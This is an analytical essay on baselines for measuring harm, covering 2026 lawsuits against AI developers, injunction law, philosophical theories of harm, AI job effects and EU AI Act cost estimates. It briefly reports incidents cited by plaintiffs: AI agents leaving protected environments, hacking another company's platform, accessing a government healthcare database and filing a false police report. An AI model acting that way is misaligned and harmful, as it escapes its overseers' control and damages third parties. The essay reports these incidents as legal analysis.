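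Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules or for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. So the subscribers don't deny the danger, but the harm they claim is a loss in the value of their subscriptions.

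The subscribers measure harm against a counterfactual baseline, the pace of improvement that competition would have produced, so a chatbot that keeps improving can still leave them worse off. They sued less than a week after Amodei's essay, when a slowdown could hardly have harmed anyone yet. Nearly all of the loss they describe is therefore in the future.

American antitrust law uses the same baseline. A buyer who proves an illegal agreement and a resulting loss can normally recover three times the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the agreement. Economists have to estimate what would have happened, which they call the "but-for world." They may compare the market before and after the agreement, or look at a similar market that the agreement did not affect. For AI, the first method would assume that progress would have continued at its pace before September.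 The second might use Meta, which the subscribers did not sue, or Chinese developers as the comparison.

Either estimate would be rough. Anthropic could argue that nobody slowed down, since METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. The subscribers could reply that most of the work came before September, and that progress would otherwise have been even faster. In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), the Supreme Court let a jury estimate what a Chicago cinema would have earned without a conspiracy among film distributors, saying that the wrongdoer should "bear the risk of the uncertainty which his own wrong has created". This helps plaintiffs prove the size of a loss, but they still have to prove that there was an agreement and that it caused them a loss.

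The agreement may be hard to prove. Altman wrote that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework of consistent safety requirements, and that it need not wait for an antitrust exemption to begin the work. A judge could read that as joining a plan or as praising a policy. The complaint also cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But those employees were asking the government to support a global effort, which the subscribers say they accept.

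If the agreement exists, the companies will want to defend it as a safety measure. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes that defense difficult. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering produces dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, since antitrust law "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". Congress had already chosen competition as the baseline, and only Congress could make an exception. The companies would have a better chance if they had agreed on particular safety standards, which courts often allow, than if they had simply agreed to slow down.

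### Nonprofits who want a ceiling

*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) began the second suit. Irreplaceable Education Fund filed it in San Francisco on November 12 with Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The complaint opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents left their supposedly protected environments at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform. It then lists later incidents, including access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also uses statements by the companies' leaders against them, such as Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent risk that the future of AI will go "really, really badly".

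News reports describe the requested order differently. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) says it would block further development. Ngugi (2026), in *Four Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, and SpaceXAI*, calls it a ceiling on how capable AI may become. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) is the most exact, reporting that the order would forbid the companies to develop or deploy systems more capable than their most capable ones on the date of the complaint. A separate request would stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into stronger models.

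On that description, a company could still release a new model if it was no more capable than its old best one. If the ceiling applies to each company separately, a company that was behind on November 12 would have to stay behind. If "most capable" includes models that a company had built but not released, the most secretive laboratory would have the highest ceiling.

The complaint is about the baseline as much as the danger. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) quotes its claim that no other industry may treat the development of unsafe products "as inevitable". The nonprofits thus reject the trend of AI development as a baseline, but they still expect it to continue, since they call today's systems "the least capable they will ever be".

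California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI improve itself recursively
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
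- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that can slip out of their makers' control

Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, and they cannot collect damages. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with AI. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss. So the nonprofits can sue because of a modest counterfactual harm, the loss of work their staff would otherwise have done, but they ask the court to prevent a permanent loss of human control.

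The companies will probably argue that no law forbids them to train stronger models. When California regulated frontier AI, it required disclosure and reporting but did not limit how capable models could be. Courts cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to condemn what the legislature has permitted. But in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court distinguished permitting an activity from merely not forbidding it, and noted that the robbery statute does not make murder lawful. By that reasoning, the lack of a ban on stronger models does not protect the companies. The nonprofits would still have to show that training such a model breaks some law or is unfair. A judge may also decline a case that would require setting complex economic policy, which seems to me the nonprofits' greatest difficulty.

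The nonprofits bear the burden of proof at trial. If they won, the burden would shift to the companies. Under California law, a party that wants to change a final injunction has to show the court that the facts or the law have changed, or that justice requires it. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026) describes the groups as urging a freeze until safety guardrails and public accountability are in place. To end such a freeze, the companies would have to persuade a judge that both were in place.

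No defendant had filed a response, and no court had ruled, by the day after the nonprofits sued. The subscribers' case is also at an early stage, since a judge must decide whether four people can represent all the other subscribers. A third case may produce a decision sooner. In June, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety. Three months later the state requested an order that would let the company develop new models only under outside oversight. The judge had not decided on the request by mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Reuters.

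### The last uncontested state

Trials take years, so a plaintiff who fears harm in the meantime asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. Judges often say the order's purpose is to preserve the status quo. The California Supreme Court defined the status quo in *United Railroads v. Superior Court* (1916) as the "last actual peaceable, uncontested status which preceded the pending controversy". Federal courts in California use almost the same words.

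The definition keeps a defendant from creating a new status quo by acting quickly. In *GoTo.com v. Walt Disney* (2000), a search company complained that the logo for Disney's web portal looked too much like the GoTo logo. Disney argued that its logo was already in use, so an order against it would upset the status quo. The federal appeals court held that the status quo was the situation before Disney started using the logo. Otherwise nobody could get an early order once the disputed conduct had begun.

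It is much harder to find the last uncontested state for AI:

| Candidate | Reason to choose it | What an order would keep in place |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2023 | The pause letter made training beyond GPT-4 a public dispute | Systems no stronger than GPT-4 |
| Early July 2026 | OpenAI's agents had not yet hacked another company | The best models of that time |
| November 12, 2026 | The nonprofits sued | The best models on that date |
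| The practice of training ever stronger models | The companies had followed it for years with no court order against them | Continued training |

The courts' phrase refers to the dispute between the parties, so a letter that other people signed in 2023 probably doesn't count. A plaintiff who relied on the 2023 date would also have to explain why it waited more than three years to sue, because courts treat long delay as a sign that the harm is not urgent. The case for the July date is stronger, since the complaint bases its account of harm on that month's escape. But the companies' agents misbehaved at different times, so this reasoning might give each defendant a different date.

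The nonprofits chose the day they sued as the cutoff for their ceiling. It is the easiest date to defend and the least demanding, because the companies keep everything they had built by then. But the status quo on that date may itself be in dispute, since the nonprofits say in the same complaint that the companies' systems were already breaking the law.

Disney began using its logo on a particular date, but training stronger models has no comparable starting point, because laboratories have always tried to make each model better than the last. A judge could reasonably find that the companies were already building stronger models before the dispute, and conclude that a ceiling would change the status quo. The definition specifies how far back a court should look, but not whether the court should describe the conditions at that time as a level or as a trend.

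*Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021) helps a little. The California Supreme Court held that an order to unseat a county supervisor who had already taken office would change the status quo, so an appeal automatically suspended it. The court distinguished this from an order to stop repeating a violation of the law, which stays in force during an appeal even if the defendant has to abandon an established practice. An order against further training looks more like the second kind, if training is unlawful at all. An order to withdraw a model that millions of people already use looks more like unseating the supervisor.

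After Florida's request, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until additional safeguards were in place. While such a pause lasts, a ban on training stronger models would match what OpenAI is already doing. A court could still impose the ban, since a company that has stopped voluntarily can start again.

### When the present state does the damage

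Some courts doubt that the status quo should matter so much. In *Canal Authority v. Callaway* (1974), a district judge had barred the federal government from lowering the water in a Florida reservoir, although the government said the high water was killing trees. The order kept the water level constant but let the damage to the trees continue. The appeals court set it aside. In *Stenberg v. Cheker Oil* (1978), another federal appeals court adopted the same reasoning and wrote that judges should focus on preventing injury, "not merely on preservation of the status quo". If the present state causes one party irreparable injury, a court may have to change it.

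Under the Supreme Court's usual test, from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a plaintiff has to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it and that the order is in the public interest. California state courts weigh mainly the first three. The status quo is not one of the *Winter* factors, but the test still depends on a baseline, because harm "without the order" is a comparison with what would otherwise happen.

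Both sides in the AI dispute can cite *Stenberg*. The nonprofits can argue that the current trend is itself the injury, so a court should not protect it. A hospital that expects a better diagnostic model next year can argue that a ceiling would make today's rate of missed tumors permanent, like the water level in the reservoir. *Stenberg* also creates a problem for the nonprofits' request, because if present systems already hack databases, a ceiling at their level would leave them running. The order against autonomous AI research wouldn't remove them either.

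### Three accounts of harm

Philosophers disagree about the baseline for harm as much as lawyers do. On the most common view, the counterfactual one, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The subscribers' claim fits this view exactly. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), the legal philosopher Stephen Perry defended a historical view, on which a person suffers harm only by becoming worse off than they were before.

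A hypothetical worker earned $50,000 a year before AI, earns $52,000 with it, and would have earned $55,000 without it. A second worker also earned $50,000 before AI but now earns $47,000, and would have earned $45,000 without AI because his industry was shrinking anyway.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI | Compared with what would have been | Compared with what was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
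| First worker | 50 | 52 | 55 | 3 worse | 2 better |
| Second worker | 50 | 47 | 45 | 2 better | 3 worse |

AI harmed the first worker and helped the second on the counterfactual account, and did the opposite on the historical account. A politician who asks people whether they earn more than before ChatGPT is using the historical baseline, and the first worker will say yes.

The 50 and the 52 appear on a payslip, but an economist has to estimate the 55. If the estimate could be wrong by 4 in either direction, the first worker's loss lies between minus 1 and 7, so she might have gained. She would probably win if she had to show that harm was more likely than not, but could lose under a stricter standard. The historical baseline avoids this uncertainty but ignores any growth she would have had.

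The simple historical account can miss serious harms. Suppose a nurse's careless mistake halts a stroke patient's recovery. The patient is no worse off than the day before, so by the simple historical account, the nurse did no harm. The counterfactual account handles this case well but fails when a second cause would soon have had the same effect. If I break your window a minute before someone else would have broken it, you are hardly worse off than you would have been without me, yet I seem to have harmed you.

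A third group of philosophers uses neither comparison. Elizabeth Harman argued in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004) that an action harms someone if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or another bad state, even if they would have been no better off without it. Seana Shiffrin's *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999) imagines a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane as gifts to islanders he can't reach any other way. One bar breaks an islander's arm. The islander is better off overall and may be glad, but Shiffrin thinks the donor harmed him and owes him something, because nobody had agreed to take that risk in exchange for gold.

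On this third account, the first worker's move from 50 to 52 is not a harm if 52 pays for a decent life, even though she missed out on 55. If 52 is too little to live on, she is in a bad state, but AI harmed her only if it helped put her there. Shiffrin's example also applies to defenses of AI based on its total benefits. A company whose agent exposes someone's medical records has harmed that person, even if the company's research later gives them a better drug.

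The nonprofits can use all three accounts to argue that hacking a database harms its owner, who is worse off than before, worse off than it would have been, and in a bad state. The accounts disagree about whether a freeze does harm by preventing gains. A patient who goes on living with a chronic disease because a ceiling prevented a cure is worse off than she would have been. But she may be no worse off than before, and the disease put her in a bad state, not the ceiling. Freezing AI therefore looks more harmful on the first account, which compares people's lives with what would have happened, than on the other two. This may be why supporters of faster progress talk so often about what people would otherwise have had.

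### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied the payroll company ADP's monthly records of millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment fell by 6 percent between late 2022 and July 2025. Employment of older workers in those occupations grew by 6 to 9 percent.

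The 6 percent fall is measured against a historical baseline, the size of the same age group's workforce when ChatGPT appeared. The paper's best-known number is measured against a counterfactual baseline. After allowing for anything that affected a whole firm at once, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. The estimate rose to 16 percent in the revised version of November 2025.

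The two original figures come from slightly different comparisons, but together they suggest a counterfactual. If employment fell to 94 percent of its old level, and that is 13 percent less than it would have been, then it would have reached about 108 percent of the old level (0.94 divided by 0.87). More than half of the estimated loss is growth that did not happen, so someone who counts only the jobs that disappeared will miss that part.

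The comparison does not describe a world without AI, however. If AI makes a firm more profitable and the firm hires more people for less exposed jobs, AI has enlarged the comparison group and the estimate overstates the loss. If AI instead reduces hiring in those jobs, the estimate understates the loss. The pattern may also have other causes, since interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies ended a hiring boom around the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms, which weakens this explanation, though exposed jobs elsewhere may have been sensitive to interest rates too.

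The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, used a different baseline in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025). It compared how fast the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with how fast it changed over the same period after office computers and the internet arrived. The mix had changed only about one percentage point more than in the early internet years, and part of the change had begun before ChatGPT existed. The share of workers in the most exposed occupations had stayed at about 18 percent. The center concluded that AI had not yet discernibly disrupted the labor market as a whole.

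The two findings are compatible. People aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so a large loss for them could hardly move a national average. The Yale baseline is also a trend that already includes much disruption, such as typists losing their jobs in the 1980s. Computers and the internet changed many people's jobs, so a finding that AI is changing jobs at a similar speed does not mean that it is harmless.

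The historical baseline also works poorly for young workers. Someone who was 23 in July 2025 was 20 when ChatGPT came out, and quite likely still in college. The fall of 6 percent comes from comparing one group of young people with another a few years older. A graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer may have no less income than she had as a student, so if we look only at income, she has suffered no harm on Perry's account. On the counterfactual account, she may have lost a career. I think the counterfactual account is clearly better here, because entry-level jobs matter mostly for what people expect to gain from them.

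### If one company stops

AI companies often say that if they don't build a powerful system, someone else will. The July statement about competitive pressure is a careful version of this argument. On the counterfactual baseline, this argument can be a complete defense. Suppose five companies are each about to release an equally dangerous system, and any one of these systems would cause the same disaster. If one company drops out, the disaster happens anyway, so that company's release makes nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been. The same is true of each of the other companies, so on this baseline none of them has harmed the victims.

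The other accounts avoid this result. The victims are worse off than before and in a bad state, and each company helped cause this, whatever its rivals would have done. American courts don't accept the defense either. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed, courts have generally held that a person who negligently started one of them is liable.

Derek Parfit gave the best-known philosophical answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes him worse off, given what the other does, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. Parfit kept the counterfactual account but applied it to the two acts together. An act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is "one of a set of acts that together harm other people". The group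 that does the harm is the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Without that restriction, the group could include Fred Astaire. Parfit would also have lived if both killers and Astaire had acted differently.

If only five companies could build the dangerous system, Parfit's principle puts all five in the group. If a Chinese laboratory would have built it too, the group has six members, and the defendants cannot excuse themselves by pointing to the sixth. But the principle doesn't settle what a company should do if the others will carry on regardless. In *Group Morality* (1987), Frank Jackson imagined a line of cars that are all driving too fast. A driver who slows down alone may cause a crash, so each may be right to keep up, even though the drivers as a group are wrong to go at that speed.

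Some companies would welcome Jackson's comparison. They say that careful laboratories should stay in the race because reckless ones would otherwise lead it. That argument depends on a careful company's participation making a difference, so a company that uses it can't also excuse its own system by saying that a rival would have built an identical one anyway.

A rival's system is also rarely identical or released at the same time. If the next company would have taken six months longer, then on the counterfactual baseline the first company is responsible for the danger arriving six months earlier, and possibly for more if its release pushes others to hurry. The same applies to benefits. A company that was only six months ahead with a cancer drug can claim credit for the patients it helped in those six months, but not for everyone who ever takes the drug. Companies that call themselves replaceable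 when discussing risks should apply the same reasoning to cures. Under several companies' safety rules, what rivals release can affect what the company requires of itself.

AI companies can slow down safely if they all slow at once, and competitors usually arrange that by agreement. The subscribers are suing over an alleged agreement of this kind, so the law that protects their baseline also helps keep true the companies' excuse that someone else will build the technology if they don't. A court order binding all the defendants would slow them all without an agreement, and the subscribers say they don't object to government rules. But the nonprofits' order would not bind a developer in China, so each of the five companies could still give the judge that excuse.

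## The cost estimates for the EU AI Act

Governments also need a baseline when they estimate what a new rule will cost. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or grade exams. In 2021, two groups of researchers estimated the Act's cost using the same data and the same years. One group's estimate was €31 billion and the other's was €2.4 billion, partly because they disagreed about what companies would have done without the Act.

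### The world without the rule

A regulatory impact assessment is a government's forecast of what a proposed rule will do. According to Yale Journal on Regulation's *Redline of 2023 OMB Draft Circular A-4*, American officials use one to learn whether a rule's benefits are likely to justify its costs, or which alternative achieves the goal most cheaply. Each cost is the difference between what would happen with the rule and what would happen without it. If a factory would have installed a filter anyway, a law requiring the filter adds nothing to the factory's costs.

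The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2024) describes an ideal method in which analysts model the whole economy with and without a rule and measure the difference. In earlier guidance, EPA (2017) called the world without the rule the "no action" baseline. This baseline is counterfactual, so analysts don't credit a rule with pollution reductions that would have happened anyway.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives federal agencies the same instruction in its Circular A-4 guidance. The 2003 version tells them to compare a rule with "the way the world would look absent the proposed action". OMB kept this approach in its revised *Circular A-4* (2023), finalized that November. The Trump administration rescinded the revision in January 2025, as *Guidance Is Not Enough* recounts, and went back to the 2003 text.

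The instruction gives an odd result when a statute already requires what the rule requires. Suppose Congress orders seat belts in all school buses, at a cost of $50 million. An agency then writes a rule that repeats the order and adds a stronger buckle, for another $10 million. Without the rule, bus companies would still have to install the belts, so the rule seems to cost only $10 million. Under the 2003 circular, agencies should use a pre-statute baseline in such cases, which puts the cost at $60 million. They may add a post-statute baseline to show the cost of the requirements they chose themselves.

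Agencies have often handled baselines badly. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, graded the analyses behind 72 American rules from 2008 to 2010. The average score for the baseline was 2.4 out of 5, and 15 rules scored one point, which suggested that the agency had asserted a baseline without evidence.

### What the Commission assumed in 2021

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021 together with its *Impact Assessment* (2021). The Commission considered options ranging from a voluntary label to duties for every AI system. It preferred duties for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It compared each option with a baseline in which the EU passed no law specifically on AI but kept updating its rules on machinery, product safety and online platforms, while companies wrote their own ethical principles.

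The cost figures came from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Commission had ordered. They took a typical AI system to be worth €170,000 and estimated the cost of meeting five requirements. The Commission did not count all five against the company that supplies the system:

| Requirement | Cost per system | How the Commission treated it |
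|---|---|---|
| Data quality | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documentation | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out for companies that follow standard practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Treated as a cost to whoever uses the system |

The three costs the Commission counted add up to about €10,800. It then assumed that companies would do about a third of this work without the Act, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or roughly 4 percent of the system's value. It expected the EU to invest up to €65 billion in AI in 2025 and assumed that 5 to 15 percent of systems would be high-risk. This gave a yearly cost of €100 million to €500 million, plus about €100 million for checking that systems complied.

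The Commission may have subtracted some of the work twice. Renda and colleagues applied their 36 percent reduction for 2025 to all five requirements together, and robustness and accuracy alone make up 37 percent of the total. If companies already do all of the robustness and accuracy work, it accounts for the whole reduction, and the cost of the other requirements should have stayed near €10,800.

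The Commission also predicted what would happen if the EU did nothing. Companies would publish more ethical principles that nobody could enforce, and bad products might turn the public against AI. It gave the example of facial recognition, a market that a forecaster in March 2020 had expected to grow 14.5 percent a year. By June IBM had stopped selling such systems, and Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales to the police. National governments would also respond to public pressure with their own laws, which might contradict each other.

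The European Commission left national AI laws out when it calculated the cost of the EU AI Act, although it thought they could cost companies as much as the Act or more. If three countries each passed a law that cost a company €6,500 per system, the company would pay €19,500 to sell one system in all three. Replacing those laws with a single EU law that cost €6,500 would save it €13,000. The Commission cited a study by the European Parliament's research service that used national laws as its baseline. That study suggested that a common EU framework on AI ethics would add €294.9 billion to the economy by 2030.

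The Commission therefore used one baseline to argue for the Act and another to estimate its cost. This was defensible, since nobody knew what the national laws would contain, and leaving them out made the Act look more expensive. But a reader who saw only the cost figures would not have known that the Commission expected companies to face similar costs even without the Act.

### The dispute over €31 billion

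In July 2021, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller 2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. Benjamin Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington.

Mueller's total can be reproduced from the Commission's study. The five requirements together cost €29,277 per system, or 17.2 percent of €170,000. In the higher of the study's two market forecasts, the EU would invest about €182 billion in AI from 2021 to 2025, and 17.2 percent of that is €31.3 billion.

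Some of the researchers behind the study replied in September, in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). CEPS is the Brussels think tank that led the study. They objected that the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which they had assumed to be 10 percent of the total. They also objected that 17 percent is the cost to a company that meets none of the requirements already, while most companies would at least check that their systems are accurate. Analysts call the work that companies would do anyway "business as usual". These are the totals for 2021 to 2025, in billions of euros, with and without each correction:

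| What the total includes | Higher market forecast | Lower market forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems, with no business as usual | 31.3 | 13.6 |
| All AI systems, after subtracting business as usual | 24.2 | 10.4 |
| High-risk systems only, with no business as usual | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| High-risk systems only, after subtracting business as usual | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Certification would raise the €2.4 billion to about €4.4 billion. Most of the gap between the two sides comes from counting only high-risk systems, which reduces the total by 90 percent, while subtracting business-as-usual costs reduces it by only 23 percent.

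Mueller agreed that the share of high-risk systems was the main point in dispute, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). His report had put about 35 percent of the economy in high-risk sectors, which would put the cost at €8.5 billion to €11 billion. CEPS answered that the Act covers particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not programs that plan timetables. I think CEPS was right, though its own 10 percent figure was also an assumption.

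The estimate of business as usual is weaker than it looks because it rests on assumptions. Renda and colleagues ranked sectors by how much they use data, reasoning that companies used to handling data would be better prepared. They assumed that the best-prepared sector, information technology, would avoid half of the cost and that transport would avoid less than 6 percent, which gave an average reduction of 9 percent. They then assumed that the other sectors would catch up, which raised the reduction to 36 percent by 2025.

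They expected this catching-up to happen around the Act's adoption, which they forecast for 2022, and attributed it partly to companies becoming familiar with their new obligations. Learning makes compliance cheaper, but companies would not learn to comply with a law that didn't exist. If the reduction stayed at 9 percent, the total for high-risk systems would be about €2.9 billion instead of €2.4 billion.

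Subtracting business as usual should reduce the estimated benefits as well as the costs. If companies would do a third of the safety work without the Act, the safety that work provides is not a benefit of the Act. The Commission described the benefits to safety and fundamental rights mostly in words, so it had no figure to reduce.

The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the internal procedures for controlling how a company develops products. Mueller included their cost and warned that a small company could pay up to €400,000. CEPS noted that this figure seemed to combine a setup cost of up to €330,000 with €71,400 for a year's maintenance, and that a company pays the full amount only if it has no system yet. Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had one, so counting it would be "misleading". A company that makes medical devices probably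 does have one, but a startup with ten employees probably doesn't. The average cost can therefore be low while the cost to new companies is high enough to keep some out of the market.

Mueller could also say that his total was too low in one respect, because it left out costs he could not quantify, such as entrepreneurs moving abroad. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) lists these costs. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission called the estimate "flawed" but the center stood by it. *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* criticized both the Commission's analysis and Mueller's.

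Both totals were wrong as forecasts for those five years, because the duties for high-risk systems had not taken effect by the end of 2025. Companies had paid only for what they did early or voluntarily.

### A delay that counts as a saving

Those duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. But the technical standards that would tell companies how to meet them were late, and many governments had not yet set up the necessary authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to many digital laws.

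The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the postponement would save companies €68 million to €204 million a year. It starts from the 2021 estimates of €100 million to €500 million for compliance and €100 million for checks, assumes that both would cost 34 percent more without standards, and counts the extra cost as the saving.

No company had yet paid any of this money. In 2021 the baseline was a Europe without the AI Act, so the duties counted as a cost. By 2025 the baseline was the adopted Act with its start date, so postponing the same duties counted as a saving. For a company that plans to sell one high-risk system in early 2027, meeting the duties costs €6,500 if standards exist and €8,710, or 34 percent more, if they don't.

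| Compared with | Effect of the postponement on the company in 2027 |
|---|---|
| What it paid in 2025 | None, because it pays nothing in either year |
| The Act as adopted | It saves up to €8,710 |
| No AI Act | None in 2027, but the duties still lie ahead |

The Commission counted only the extra €2,210, presumably because it expected the company to pay the rest later. But the Act exempts most systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A company that sells its system during the delay may never have to pay, so the saving could be larger than the Commission estimated.

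The 34 percent comes from a survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early. Of those that answered the question, 20 percent expected their costs to rise by more than 80 percent, 13.33 percent expected a rise of 50 to 80 percent, and 26.67 percent expected 20 to 50 percent. The rest could not give a figure. Using 80 for the first group and the midpoints for the other two gives 0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35, or almost exactly 34. So the Commission seems to have treated the 40 percent who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57 percent, and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million.

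The survey had 44 responses in total, and the published percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered this question. If 15 did, the estimate for the whole EU is based on the nine that gave a figure.

The largest saving from the AI changes, €222.75 million a year, came from dropping a duty, in force since February 2025, on companies to make sure their staff understand AI. The Commission assumed that the duty cost each of about 223,000 companies €1,000 beyond the training they would give anyway. The European Parliament and national governments had added it after 2021, so the original assessment never included its cost. This saving is larger than the lowest 2021 estimate of the cost of all the high-risk duties and checks together.

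The Commission expected the AI changes to save a total of €297 million to €433 million a year. Its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) advertised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 for the whole package, which also covers data protection, cookies and reports of cyberattacks. The AI changes would provide at most about a quarter of that. Even that share is probably too high, because officials listed the saving from the postponement as annual, although it can last only as long as the standards are missing.

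If the adopted Act is the baseline, postponing it also causes losses. Someone rejected by a biased hiring program in 2027 loses protection that the Act would have given them. The Commission acknowledged that the postponement could delay the benefits for fundamental rights and judged this proportionate, but did not quantify the loss. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* called the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, and criticized the Commission for not fully assessing the package's effects.

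The Commission's best answer is that companies might have found the duties unworkable without standards. People would then have had less protection in 2027 than the Act provided for, so they lose less from the delay. But companies that could not comply might not have spent the money either, which would also make the saving smaller.

The final version replaced the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, the duties will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027 and to systems built into products from August 2, 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties were originally due to start. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the law also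 prohibits some practices the Act had allowed. The November estimate did not cover the cost of these prohibitions.

The new dates are now the baseline, so if the EU postponed the duties again in 2027, officials could report another saving. A government that adopted a law and then postponed it every year could report savings every time, even though companies had never paid anything to comply. Comparing each postponement with a world without the law, as American agencies do for statutes, would show that companies had saved nothing. The 2023 draft of Circular A-4 also told agencies to account carefully for what companies had already spent when a rule is delayed, since a delay doesn't recover that money.

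### When AI changes faster than the forecast

In 2021 the Commission noted that most AI systems were still rule-based, meaning they followed instructions written by programmers. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later. The Commission's cost estimates assumed that a typical system was a €170,000 project, often built for one customer. They did not cover the duties for general-purpose models that legislators added during the negotiations.

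Officials were unsure how many companies used AI. In 2021 the Commission relied on a survey in which 42 percent of European companies said they did, and it expected the share to pass half within two years. In 2025 it used official statistics that put the share at 13.5 percent of companies with at least ten employees. The second figure was lower because the two sources counted different companies and different technologies. If the Commission had used 42 percent again, the estimated saving from dropping the training duty would have been €693 million instead of €223 million.

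Analysts could assume that AI will stay at its current level, but an assessment that did so in 2021 would have missed most of the systems that worry regulators now. They could instead extend the trend, but the two market forecasts for 2025 were already far apart, at €32 billion and €66 billion. The Mercatus Center recommends that agencies acknowledge such uncertainty and, if necessary, compare a rule with several baselines. For AI, one baseline could assume that progress continues and another that it slows. If a rule looked worthwhile under both, officials would not need to know which was right.

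Documentation and information for users make up about three-quarters of the €10,800 in compliance costs that the Commission counted, and better AI could do much of that paperwork. Faster progress could therefore make a rule cheaper per system while increasing the number of systems it covers and the harm they could do.

### A disaster that has never happened

Forecasters can extend a market trend, but they have no trend to extend for a disaster that has never happened. If they leave it out of the baseline, they treat its probability as zero. A rule whose only purpose is to prevent such a disaster would then have costs and no benefits, and delaying it would seem to do no harm.

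To include an AI disaster in a cost estimate, analysts have to assume how likely it is without the Act, how much damage it would do, and how much the Act would reduce its likelihood. They also have to guess what laboratories would do voluntarily. The lack of a disaster so far is little help in estimating the likelihood. If the chance of a disaster were p every year, the chance of four years without one would be (1 − p)^4, which falls to 5 percent only when p reaches about 53 percent. The four years since ChatGPT's release are therefore strong evidence only against a yearly risk above about half, and even that assumes the risk stays the same while AI becomes more capable.

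When the probability of a harm is hard to estimate, the 2003 circular recommends calculating how much a rule would have to reduce it to be worth its cost. American officials have used this method for rules against terrorism. The 2021 estimates for the AI Act reach at most €600 million a year, including the checks. At that cost, the Act would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of a €1 trillion disaster by 6 in 10,000, or of a €100 billion disaster by 6 in 1,000. The calculation doesn't show whether the Act would achieve such reductions.

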